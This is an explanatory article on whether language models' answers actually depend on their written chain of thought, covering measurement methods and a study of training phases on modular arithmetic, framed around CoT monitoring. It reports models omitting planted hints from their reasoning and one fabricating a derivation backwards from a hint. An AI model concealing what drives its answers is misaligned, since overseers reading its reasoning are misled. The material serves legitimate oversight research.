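# How reliance on intermediate reasoning steps changes during neural network training

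## What it means for a model to rely on its written steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. A model relies on these steps to the degree that its final answer causally depends on them. A model can write correct steps and still compute the answer from the question alone, although readers tend to assume that the steps show how it reached the answer. Reliance can rise or fall during training.

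Whether a model relies on its written steps matters because developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another, and the monitor often reads the reasoning text along with the actions. If the answer does not depend on the steps, an overseer who reads them learns little about what produced it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports from tests on unreleased models that several properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening.

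### How models learn to write steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is zero when the probability is 1, is about 0.69 when the probability is one half, and keeps growing as the probability shrinks. To produce text, the model picks one token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

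Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic modulo 97, which uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around like a clock, so that −1 becomes 96. In one example, 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, the question comes before the first arrow, the written step between the arrows, and the answer at the end. Each number and symbol is one token, making eleven in all. When the model predicts the eleventh token, its input contains both the question and the written step, and it can rely on either or both to compute the answer.

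Large models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on enormous amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this prediction on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps and answers, and training makes outputs that receive high rewards more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the final answer. Training with an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

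These stages pull the written steps in different directions. Pretraining and SFT push the text towards imitation of human writing, and training on human preferences pushes it towards whatever looks good to people, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain. Training for reasoning adds a separate incentive, which is to write whatever helps to solve the problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, compare the steps in this stage to the network's internal activations. Nobody grades them directly, and they change only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. (Some developers do grade the steps as well, a practice called process supervision.)

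The standard forms of this training don't measure whether a model relies on its written steps. Next-token prediction separately scores how well the model predicts the step and the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the answer. Neither method penalizes a model that writes a correct step, ignores it, and still answers correctly.

### Why written steps can help

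Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. To predict a token, the model runs these layers once, from bottom to top. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so many operations can run in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can run in sequence. The lower layers cannot use a result that first appears in the top layer, because they have already run.

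Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. Once the model has written a result as a token, that token enters the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can work on it. In the example, a model that has written 18 only has to subtract. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory, and point out that in a transformer it is the only way information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones.

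Brown-Cohen and colleagues broke the calculation inside a model into simple operations on one or two numbers each, then calculated an upper bound on the longest series of such operations between one token and the next. At the maximum text length, the bound is 11,662 operations for the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion parameters, and 4,490 for the smallest, which has 1 billion. The bound grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, so doubling the text adds 20 operations for the larger model and 8 for the smaller. It is therefore a fair approximation to say that a given transformer does a fixed amount of serial computation per token.

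That depends on the model's design, though, which can change. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that across models with published weights, opaque serial depth varies mostly with the number of layers and has grown slowly. They cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models that passed internal states instead of words from one token to the next could have far greater depth and do long calculations that never appear in the text.

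Besides adding depth, written steps help a model connect facts that it never saw together in training. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use two associations it has seen often, whereas a direct answer would need one it has hardly seen. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables linked in a chain, then trained transformers on artificial data in which each sample contained only some of the variables. Intermediate steps improved the models' estimates only when the samples were local, meaning that variables with a strong influence on each other tended to appear together.

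So written steps can be useful in general but go unused in a particular case. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of writing out reasoning, where a model cannot finish the task without it, from a mere propensity to do so. The three-layer transformers that Wang and colleagues trained could learn to do both operations in 2×9−19 in a single pass, so writing out a step isn't necessary. This makes the calculation a good test case, because the model could learn to get the answer without using the step.

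### One edited number, three possible answers

Suppose a model has written 2×9−19 → 18−19 → and is about to give its answer. A researcher replaces the 18 with 30 and lets the model continue. This change is called an intervention. The text now contradicts itself, because the question still leads to 96 while the edited step, 30−19, leads to 11.

A model that uses stepwise reasoning answers 11 because it computes the answer from the written step, not directly from the question. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow means that changing one thing can change another. In the graph for this model, arrows run from the question to the step and from the step to the answer, but not directly from the question to the answer. The question affects the answer only by determining which step the model writes, so it has no effect once the step is overwritten.

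A skip-step model answers 96. Its graph has one arrow from the question to the step and another from the question to the answer, but none between the step and the answer. The model writes the 18 correctly but doesn't use it, so the researcher could replace it with any number from 0 to 96 without changing the answer.

Mixed reasoning has all three arrows, from question to step, question to answer, and step to answer. When the question and the step agree, a mixed model confidently answers 96. After the edit, it spreads its probability over many numbers instead of settling on 96 or 11. In the idealised form that Wang and colleagues describe, the probability is spread evenly over all 97 numbers, giving each about 1%.

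Perfect stepwise or skip-step reasoning, as Wang and colleagues define it, must hold for every possible pairing of a question with a step, and real networks only come close. In a large model answering questions in ordinary language, reliance is a matter of degree and can differ from one question to the next. The causal picture still applies, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses nearly the same one for ordinary prompts. Information should travel from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and a direct path from prompt to answer counts as a shortcut.

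### Reliance, consistency and disclosure

Much of the literature discusses these matters under the word "faithfulness", and the word covers at least three properties that can come apart.

A chain is consistent if it agrees with the correct derivation. The chain 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96 is consistent, as anyone can check by reading it, but reading it does not reveal where the 96 came from, since a skip-step model produces the same chain. An answer can also depend entirely on an inconsistent chain, as when a stepwise model mistakenly writes 30−19 instead of 18−19 and then answers 11.

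Disclosure concerns what the steps leave out. Suppose someone adds to the question a remark that the answer is probably 50. A model might write 69−19 and then 50, without mentioning the remark. If someone changed the 69 in that step to 70, the model might well answer 51. The answer would then rely on the step, even though the step itself came from the unmentioned hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case in a real model. Researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, and an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would fit.

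Hint experiments of this kind supply some of the best-known figures on faithfulness. In one that Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These figures measure how often a model mentions an influence on its answer, not whether the answer would have changed if someone had edited the steps.

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. Causal relevance and causal dependence together amount to reliance. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. Completeness is disclosure of the critical causes. Soundness means following proper standards of reasoning, which is close to consistency, but they sensibly add that a model may reason badly, in which case a faithful account of its reasoning would contain the mistake. In one of their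 examples, a single chain fails in several ways. A model working out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets 30. The written step is wrong, the model doesn't disclose the correction, and the answer didn't come from the written value.

Other papers define faithfulness differently. *FACT-E* (2026) uses "intra-chain faithfulness" to mean the logical connection between steps and the correctness of their content, which is a form of consistency. Wang and colleagues give two definitions, one based on consistency and one on intervention. They treat the second as stronger because a model that computes a step correctly, and then correctly computes the answer from that step alone, will also produce consistent chains. The choice of definition affects results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier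 work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. A claim that a model is "unfaithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property the experimenters tested.

### Why correct examples do not settle the matter

Training only on correct step-by-step solutions does not require a model to learn to reason step by step, because in every correct chain the step and the question lead to the same answer. Given 2×9−19 → 18−19 →, the stepwise rule and the skip-step rule both give 96, and so does the mixed rule, since the step and the question do not conflict. All three rules assign the correct token a probability of 1, so each has a loss of zero.

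More correct examples would not help distinguish the stepwise rule from the skip-step rule. For any given question, 97 different numbers could in principle appear where the product belongs, and only one is correct. The two rules give the same answer for that number and different answers for the other 96, so correct examples never include a case where the rules disagree. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether training on such chains could produce stepwise reasoning at all.

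Worked solutions in ordinary language have much the same ambiguity whenever the question contains everything needed for the answer, although for a hard enough problem the skip-step rule may be more than a model can carry out in one pass. Something other than the correctness of its examples must therefore lead a model to one rule, such as errors in the data or the relative difficulty of the rules, and a model can switch rules as training continues. An experimenter can't tell which rule a model is using by watching it solve problems correctly. The experiment needs chains in which the question and the step disagree, and the experimenter has to make them because a well-trained model seldom writes them on its own.

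## How reliance on written steps is measured

Researchers estimate reliance on written steps by comparing a model's steps with its answers, replacing steps, cutting the chain short, or looking for the answer in the network's activations. These methods can give different scores for the same model, so interpreting a score requires knowing what it measures.

### Comparing steps with answers

The cheapest approach is to collect a model's chains and check them. If a model often writes a wrong step and still gives the right answer, the answer probably came from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues turn this idea into two reasoning inconsistency ratios, which share a numerator:

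RIR₁ = (chains with a wrong step and a right answer) ÷ (chains with a wrong step)

RIR₂ = (chains with a wrong step and a right answer) ÷ (chains with a right answer)

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small transformers on artificial facts and used a related measure. They record final-answer accuracy, which ignores the steps, and full-sequence accuracy, which requires both the steps and the answer to be correct. The difference between them is what they call the unfaithfulness gap. Subtracting one from the other leaves the chains with a right answer and a wrong step, so the gap is the same count again, this time divided by all chains. (On their sorting task this holds only roughly, because they give partial credit for answers.)

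Here are five invented chains in the modulo-97 arithmetic of Wang and colleagues. The last two columns show what happens when an experimenter overwrites the first number of the step.

| Chain | Errors | Edited step | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96 | none | 30−19 | 96 |
| 3×5−4 → 15−4 → 11 | none | 40−4 | 36 |
| 4×6+10 → 24+10 → 34 | none | 70+10 | 34 |
| 5×7−5 → 36−5 → 30 | step | 12−5 | 30 |
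| 6×8+1 → 47+1 → 48 | step and answer | 20+1 | 21 |

Only the chain with 36−5 has a wrong step but a right answer. Two chains have a wrong step, so RIR₁ is 1/2. Four have a right answer, so RIR₂ is 1/4. Final-answer accuracy is 4/5 and full-sequence accuracy is 3/5, so the gap is 1/5. The same chain therefore produces an unfaithfulness figure of 50%, 25% or 20%, depending on the denominator. RIR₁ is also unstable for a model that seldom makes mistakes, because it is calculated from very few chains.

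None of the three figures distinguishes the chain that begins 2×9−19 from the one that begins 3×5−4. Both chains are correct, but after the edit the model still answers 96 on one and switches to 36 on the other.

### Replacing a step

The interventional non-flip rate (INR) of Wang and colleagues is the share of cases in which the model's most probable answer stays the same after a random number replaces the one in the step. The INR in the table is 3/5. A perfect skip-step model scores 1, while a perfect stepwise model scores about 0.01 because the random number equals the original one time in 97.

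This rate registers only changes in the top answer. If an edit cuts the probability of 96 from 0.95 to 0.40 and no other number overtakes it, the answer has not flipped, although the edit clearly had an effect. For this reason Wang and colleagues also compare the whole set of answer probabilities before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities P before and Q after, it is

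D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

summed over the possible answers x. In plain words, it measures how badly Q would predict answers that really follow P. It is zero when the two are identical. If a model moves from 90% on one answer and 10% on another to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the two probabilities trade places, it is about 1.76. Averaged over many edited chains, this gives the interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS), where a high value indicates reliance on the step. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

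Neither score separates stepwise from mixed reasoning well, because in both modes the edit drives the model away from its original answer. Entropy helps here. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) · ln P(x)

A model that puts all its probability on one answer has an entropy of 0, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 97 numbers has an entropy of ln 97, or about 4.57. After an edit, a stepwise model puts most of its probability on a new answer, whereas a mixed model spreads its probability out. Wang and colleagues average the entropy over the chains the model writes and call the result prediction entropy. They also label a model's mode during training by finding which of three reference patterns it has the smallest KL divergence from. The patterns are perfect stepwise answers, perfect skip-step answers and, for chains in which the question and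 step conflict, an even spread of probability.

One of their experiments shows how far consistency and intervention can part ways. They trained one model on error-free chains in the usual order, such as 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, and another on the same material with question and step swapped, as in 18−19 → 2×9−19 → 96. In the usual order, both inconsistency ratios were 0. In the swapped order, RIR₁ was 1.00 and RIR₂ was 0.99. Yet the intervention scores, for which the experimenters still edited the 18 in 18−19, barely moved. The IDS went from 24.7 to 26.0, and the non-flip rate stayed close to 0. (A sentence in the paper gives the change in the ratios the other way round, but its table and its argument support this direction.)

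Both models computed the answer from the short expression, 18−19, which is easier to use, but a different expression counted as the written step for each model. The scoring probably adds to the effect. The expression 18−19 doesn't determine which product the reference chain contains, since 96 pairs of numbers multiply to 18 modulo 97. If a model writes 3×6−19 where the reference has 2×9−19, the step is valid but counts as wrong. A model that picked a pair at random would match the reference about once in 96 attempts, which fits the 0.99.

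In the swapped order, 18−19 is the question, so a low non-flip rate after an intervention edits it shows that the model relies on the question. To test whether the model relies on its written step, an experimenter would have to edit 2×9−19 instead.

A changed answer can also mislead, because a confused model may change its answer arbitrarily. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, therefore counts only the answer that the edited step implies. The model tracks the letters A to D in four numbered boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. For example, if the true arrangement after a step is B, A, C, D, Xin might overwrite it with D, A, C, B. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3, a model that continues with D, C, A, B has followed the edit, and one that continues with B, C, A, D has corrected it. Any other continuation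 is a different error or unreadable output. The follows-edit rate is the share of edited runs in which the continuation and the final answer both match the edited arrangement.

This works because the correct consequence of every edit is known. In an ordinary word problem, an altered number usually contradicts something still in the question, so a capable model may detect the error and recompute the number. Xin's edit supplies a complete, legal arrangement, so a model could recover the true one only by redoing every swap from the beginning. But Xin points out that a model that follows the edit could still be running some parallel calculation inside the network.

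For ordinary benchmarks, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a graded score called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The experimenters corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds its nearest rival's:

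NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) ÷ |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. At a score of 100 the correct answer no longer leads, and above 100 another answer has overtaken it. Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make different models comparable, but this constant cancels out because it is in both the numerator and the denominator.

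Two features of NLDD complicate its interpretation. Since the procedure deletes the steps after the corrupted one, a high score may reflect their absence as much as the corruption. The score can also be negative, which means that the chain lowered the model's confidence. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on a set of logic puzzles while getting 99% of them right. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that its answers did not depend on the chain, but independence would give a score near zero.

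### Models too weak to use a step

A model with a low follows-edit rate may have ignored the edited step, or it may have tried to use it and failed. When Xin tested the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, it followed the edit in 16% of runs, returned to the true arrangement in 4%, and ended up with some other wrong arrangement in 77%. The model mostly could not keep track of the boxes, since one that ignored the edit and solved the puzzle from the question should have returned to the true arrangement far more often.

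In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and altered its chains of thought in four ways. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake and let the model write the rest. Rewording the chain made little difference. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not explain why chains helped.

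To summarise the effect of the cuts, the researchers plotted how often the shortened chain led to the same answer as the full one, and measured the area above that curve. An area of 0 means cutting the chain never changed the answer. The area was 0.44 for algebra problems and 0.02 for easy school science questions, which the model could mostly answer without a chain.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a shortcut, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. A higher share suggests that the model relies less on the chain. On six of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than both larger and smaller models. The larger models may not have needed the chain, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller ones could not yet use it.

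Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested other families of models and found a more specific cause. Some weak models favour a particular letter whatever the question. A model that nearly always picks A will give the same answer with and without a chain, and so look unreliant, although it has hardly used the question either. Their correction is

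normalised score = (same answer with and without a chain) ÷ (same letter after shuffling the options)

where the model answers without a chain in both parts of the denominator. Suppose a weak model gives the same answer 90% of the time, and also keeps the same letter 90% of the time after a shuffle. Its score is 1. A strong model with the same 90% in the numerator follows the right option to its new position, so it keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time and scores 3.6. The weak model no longer looks as unreliant as the strong one.

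After this correction, a linear fit between accuracy and the unfaithfulness score explained 74% of the variance, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate of changed answers is a poor measure of faithfulness. This seems justified, but part of the correlation may come from the correction itself, because it divides by a small number when a model can find the right option wherever it appears, which raises that model's score.

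A more direct remedy is to score only cases that the model first got right. Xin recalculated the follows-edit rate on problems where the model's own, unedited chain was correct up to the point of the edit. This raised the rate from 0.18 to 0.44 for the post-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B. Ye and colleagues likewise keep only problems that the model answered correctly. Xin's filter does not remove the problem entirely, because it checks only the steps before the edit. Following the edit also requires correct steps after it, and a small model can get the earlier steps right but the later ones wrong. Requiring the whole unedited chain to be correct would be stricter.

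Filtering out wrong answers also discards many unfaithful chains. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic scores with human annotations and found that 69% of the annotated unfaithfulness occurred on wrong answers. They measured detection as the probability that a score ranks an unfaithful chain above a faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The scores reached 0.63 to 0.67 on correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language model prompted to judge the chains did better, at 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

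### Cutting the chain short

Truncation avoids the need to invent a plausible error. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use it in a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), which they tracked on 40 tasks during reinforcement learning. For a chain of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it sees only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability with the full chain. Then

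CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), for k from 1 to T

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the two sets of probabilities from their mean. Here each set has only two outcomes, "this answer" and "anything else". Unlike KL divergence, JS is the same whichever set comes first and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

In a hypothetical chain of ten tokens, the answer has a probability of 0.01 until the last token and 0.99 after it. The divergence between 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.637, and nine of the ten prefixes differ from the full chain by that amount, so CIR is 0.57. If the answer had a probability of 0.99 from the start, CIR would be 0.

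Now suppose the model reaches the answer at the third token and uses the other seven to check it. Only two prefixes fall short, and CIR drops to 0.13. Another twenty tokens of checking would lower it to 0.04, close to the score of a model that never needed the chain, even though the first three tokens are as necessary as before. The score is low because CIR averages over the whole chain, and most of the chain comes after the answer.

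Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning chains of three models after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. They kept only problems on which the chain made a large difference. A single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, usually produced most of the rise in confidence. In one model's mathematics chains, this jump was typically 4.6 times larger than the next largest. In a Gemma 4 model, the boundary came after only 13% to 23% of the chain's tokens, so a truncation score averaged over tokens would be low even though the model needed the chain.

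After the boundary, models often wrote sentences that seemed to question or recheck the answer, but their confidence stayed essentially the same. Scalena and colleagues call these steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the outcome. Their own corruption test suggests something a little weaker. They altered some of the numbers in chains that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The early steps therefore matter much more, but heavy damage to the later ones still changed more than a quarter of the answers. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake.

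A more basic limit of truncation is that it tests what a model can do with less text, which may differ from what it does with the full text. For example, a model might be able to solve 2×9−19 without written steps but still compute the answer from 18−19 when that step is written out. Truncation would leave its answer unchanged, but replacing the 18 with another number would change it.

Yu and colleagues pair CIR with a second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which measures whether another model can reach the answer from the chain. They delete the stated answer from the chain and give the rest to this other model, the verifier, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. SR is a property of the text, not of the model that wrote it. A verifier that reads 18−19 can work out 96 without the question, so the chain is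 sufficient even if a skip-step model wrote it and ignored it. Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive, since a chain can score 1 with some steps missing. A low SR is more informative because it shows that the chain is too vague to check.

### Looking for the answer in the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the network's internal activations. If a probe can predict the answer before the written steps have made much progress toward it, the answer may already be fixed.

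*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes, forced early answers, and a monitor that reads only the text. On MMLU, which has exam questions from a broad range of subjects, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually along the chain. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that activations can encode an answer before the reasoning text.

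Some probes are trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead tracks when the model's preference for its own eventual answer becomes stable, which also shows when the model commits to a wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to classify each sentence as coming before any guess, during a passing guess or after the final one, and used them to stop reasoning chains early. This saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The training labels came from truncation, so the probes share the weaknesses of that method.

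Finding an answer in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates three questions: whether a probe can read a piece of information, whether its success reflects the network or just the probe's own capacity to learn, and whether the information affects the output. In Gemma-2-9B, Ye and colleagues found that probes recovered the nesting depth of brackets with 82% accuracy on a task where the model itself solved none of the problems. An early answer might likewise be provisional, and researchers still have to change the written steps to find out whether the model would drop it if they led elsewhere.

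### Hints, and why scores disagree

Hint experiments measure whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, not how much the answer depends on the written steps. They plant a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and count how many chains of thought mention it among the cases where it made the model switch to B.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked whether chains that a hint test classes as unfaithful can still affect the answer. On three small open models, the test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had relied on some chains that never mentioned the hint. They also found through causal analysis that part of the hint's effect passed through the chain.

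Another test, called FUR, trains the model to forget the content of a single step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable chains passed, meaning that the answer changed for at least one step. The pattern reversed for gemma-3-4b, with more chains passing the dots test and fewer passing FUR. This difference makes sense because the model answers without a chain in FUR, so FUR tests knowledge stored in the weights, while the dots test concerns the written chain.

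Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that don't mention the hint are merely incomplete. When they sampled sixteen chains per question instead of one, the probability that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b, but it hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. So the model can mention the professor, though an overseer who reads only one chain may not see it do so. The reported rate of mentions also depends heavily on how they are counted. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a classifier that searches for words related to the hint measures something different from a language model that judges the chain.

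Such disagreement makes a new score hard to validate, because there is seldom a trusted score to compare it with. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* predicted which of two models would score higher from how much each verbalizes, then tested several scores on them. Scores based on entropy matched the prediction, as did scores based on gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the input. A KL-based score for whether the chain is necessary gave the opposite order. That score might be flawed, but the prediction was based on how much the models verbalize, and a sound measure of reliance could rank them differently.

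## Four phases in a small model trained on arithmetic

Throughout training, Wang and colleagues measured how their models used the written step in modulo-97 arithmetic, the task in the examples above. This task suits the purpose because the experimenters know which answer each rule produces for every combination of question and step. In the run they describe most fully, the model first relied on its written steps and later stopped, and it became more accurate when it stopped.

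### The chains and the noise

Each training example is a chain like 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96. Wang and colleagues made 2,000,000 examples by drawing the numbers in the question at random and working out the step and the answer. They corrupted some examples by replacing numbers in the question or the written step with random ones. Prompt noise is the fraction of examples with a corrupted question, as in 2×40−19 → 18−19 → 96. Reasoning noise is the fraction with a corrupted step, as in 2×9−19 → 55−19 → 96.

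The noise never changes the answer, which in both of these chains is still 96, the correct answer to the original question. A model that computes its answers from the question will therefore be right whenever the question is intact, and one that computes them from the step will be right whenever the step is intact. With prompt noise of 0.01 and reasoning noise of 0.1, the first model is right about 99% of the time and the second about 90%. Unlike error-free examples, these examples favour computing from the question, but only because of the roughly 11% of chains in which the question and the step conflict.

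The model is a transformer with three layers. Each layer has two attention heads, which let the model use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. The model represents each token internally as 128 numbers. It has roughly 600,000 weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than the larger Gemma 3 model mentioned earlier. Training took 62,500 weight updates and about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. The loss covers only the tokens from the first arrow onwards, so the model learns to predict the step and the answer but not the random numbers in the question.

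### One run from start to finish

With prompt noise of 0.01 and reasoning noise of 0.1, the model went through four phases. The last column shows how the model typically responded in each phase to a chain with a corrupted step.

| Phase | Accuracy | Response to 2×9−19 → 55−19 → |
|---|---|---|
| Format following | low | no reliable answer |
| Stepwise reasoning | about 90% | 36 |
| Mixed reasoning | about 90% | probability spread over many numbers |
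| Skip-step reasoning | about 99% | 96 |

The model first learned where to put operators and arrows. Wang and colleagues scored how often it placed them correctly, and this score rose from 0 to 1 within about 1,000 updates, less than 2% of the training run. At that stage, a model might write 2×9−19 → 41−19 → 63, which is laid out correctly but has wrong arithmetic.

It then learned to compute the answer from the written step. This is the easier rule, since 18−19 needs one operation and 2×9−19 needs two. Accuracy rose and levelled off at about 90%, because a model that uses only the step cannot detect when the step is corrupt. If the step reads 55−19 instead of 18−19, it answers 36. Anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading its chain of thought would like it to stay in this phase, because even its wrong answers follow from the written step.

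During the mixed phase, accuracy stayed flat, but the model was still learning, and its behaviour on conflicting chains was changing. When the question pointed to 96, it no longer answered 36 with confidence but spread its probability over many answers. This did not raise accuracy, because a hesitant wrong answer counts the same as a confident one. In theory, accuracy should even fall by about one percentage point, because the model now also hesitates when the question is corrupt and the step is sound. The training loss kept falling because it penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

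Finally, the model learned to compute the answer from the question alone. It answered 96 whatever the step contained, and accuracy rose to about 99%, the limit set by the prompt noise. It kept writing steps in the same format because training still rewarded it for predicting them. The gain of nine percentage points came entirely from chains with a wrong step that the model had learned to ignore.

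### How a checkpoint gets its label

Wang and colleagues had the model write steps for 1,000 test questions and labelled each checkpoint with the nearest of the three reference patterns described earlier. For 2×9−19 → 55−19 →, the stepwise pattern puts all the probability on 36, the skip-step pattern puts it all on 96, and the mixed pattern spreads it evenly.

Only the conflicting chains can distinguish the stepwise pattern from the skip-step pattern. Wang and colleagues averaged the distance to the even spread over conflicting chains alone, but averaged the other two distances over all chains. Exactly when one label replaces another depends partly on this choice.

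The method also assigns a label when none of the three patterns fits well. Suppose a model gave half its probability to 36 and half to 96. Its answer would depend on both the question and the step, but its probabilities would be nothing like an even spread over 97 numbers. None of the three patterns describes such a model, although it is close to the best possible model at some noise levels.

### When the question is no more reliable than the step

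Wang and colleagues trained a second model with both kinds of noise at 0.1. It passed through format following and stepwise reasoning, reached the mixed phase, and was still there after 62,500 updates. They give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they attribute the result to the loss, which they claim is smallest when the model combines the question with the step. In the appendix, they compare the model's probabilities with the best possible ones, find that a gap remained, and suggest that the model was stuck at a local minimum or a saddle point, a region where small changes to the weights bring little or no improvement.

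The argument in the appendix is stronger. If the question and the step are equally reliable and they disagree, one of them is probably right, so the best prediction gives each of their two answers nearly half the probability. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all the possible answers is responding to the conflict but not using the information about which two are likely. Combining the two sources reduces the loss, but this model was not combining them in the best way.

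In a third run the question was the less reliable source, with prompt noise of 0.1 and reasoning noise of 0.01. The model settled into stepwise reasoning, and its predictions came close to the best possible. Switching to the skip-step rule would have lowered its accuracy from about 99% to about 90%. (One figure caption credits this run with three phases, but most of the paper's evidence fits only format following and stepwise reasoning.)

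Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on chains of thought may make models less faithful by encouraging them to skip steps. The third run qualifies that warning, since the model trained for just as long and kept using its steps. Long training gave the first model time to learn the skip-step rule, but the rule was useful because of the noise.

### What changes inside the network

The prediction entropy, or spread of the answer probabilities, rose as the model entered the mixed phase and fell as skip-step reasoning took over. The rise came from the conflicting chains, because the mixed model was confident about the other chains. A model that was just getting better at arithmetic might have grown steadily more certain. The loss fell throughout, and most of its sharp drops coincided with a change of phase.

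Wang and colleagues also examined the top layer's hidden states, the 128 numbers from which the model calculates its prediction. They plotted the path of these states during training in two dimensions, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The path changed direction when the phase changed, twice in the run with equal noise and once in the run that ended in stepwise reasoning. The plot doesn't use the three reference patterns, so it is useful confirmation of the phase changes.

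Two further scores compare how the network processes consistent and conflicting chains. For the hidden-state contrast, the experimenters take one chain of each kind and, for each, find the largest absolute value in the final layer's output at the answer position. They then take the absolute difference between the two values and average it over pairs. The attention contrast uses the table of scores that determines how strongly each position in the last layer attends to every other. The experimenters subtract one chain's table from the other's and measure the most that the resulting matrix can stretch any vector. A large result means that the network distributes its attention very differently over the two chains.

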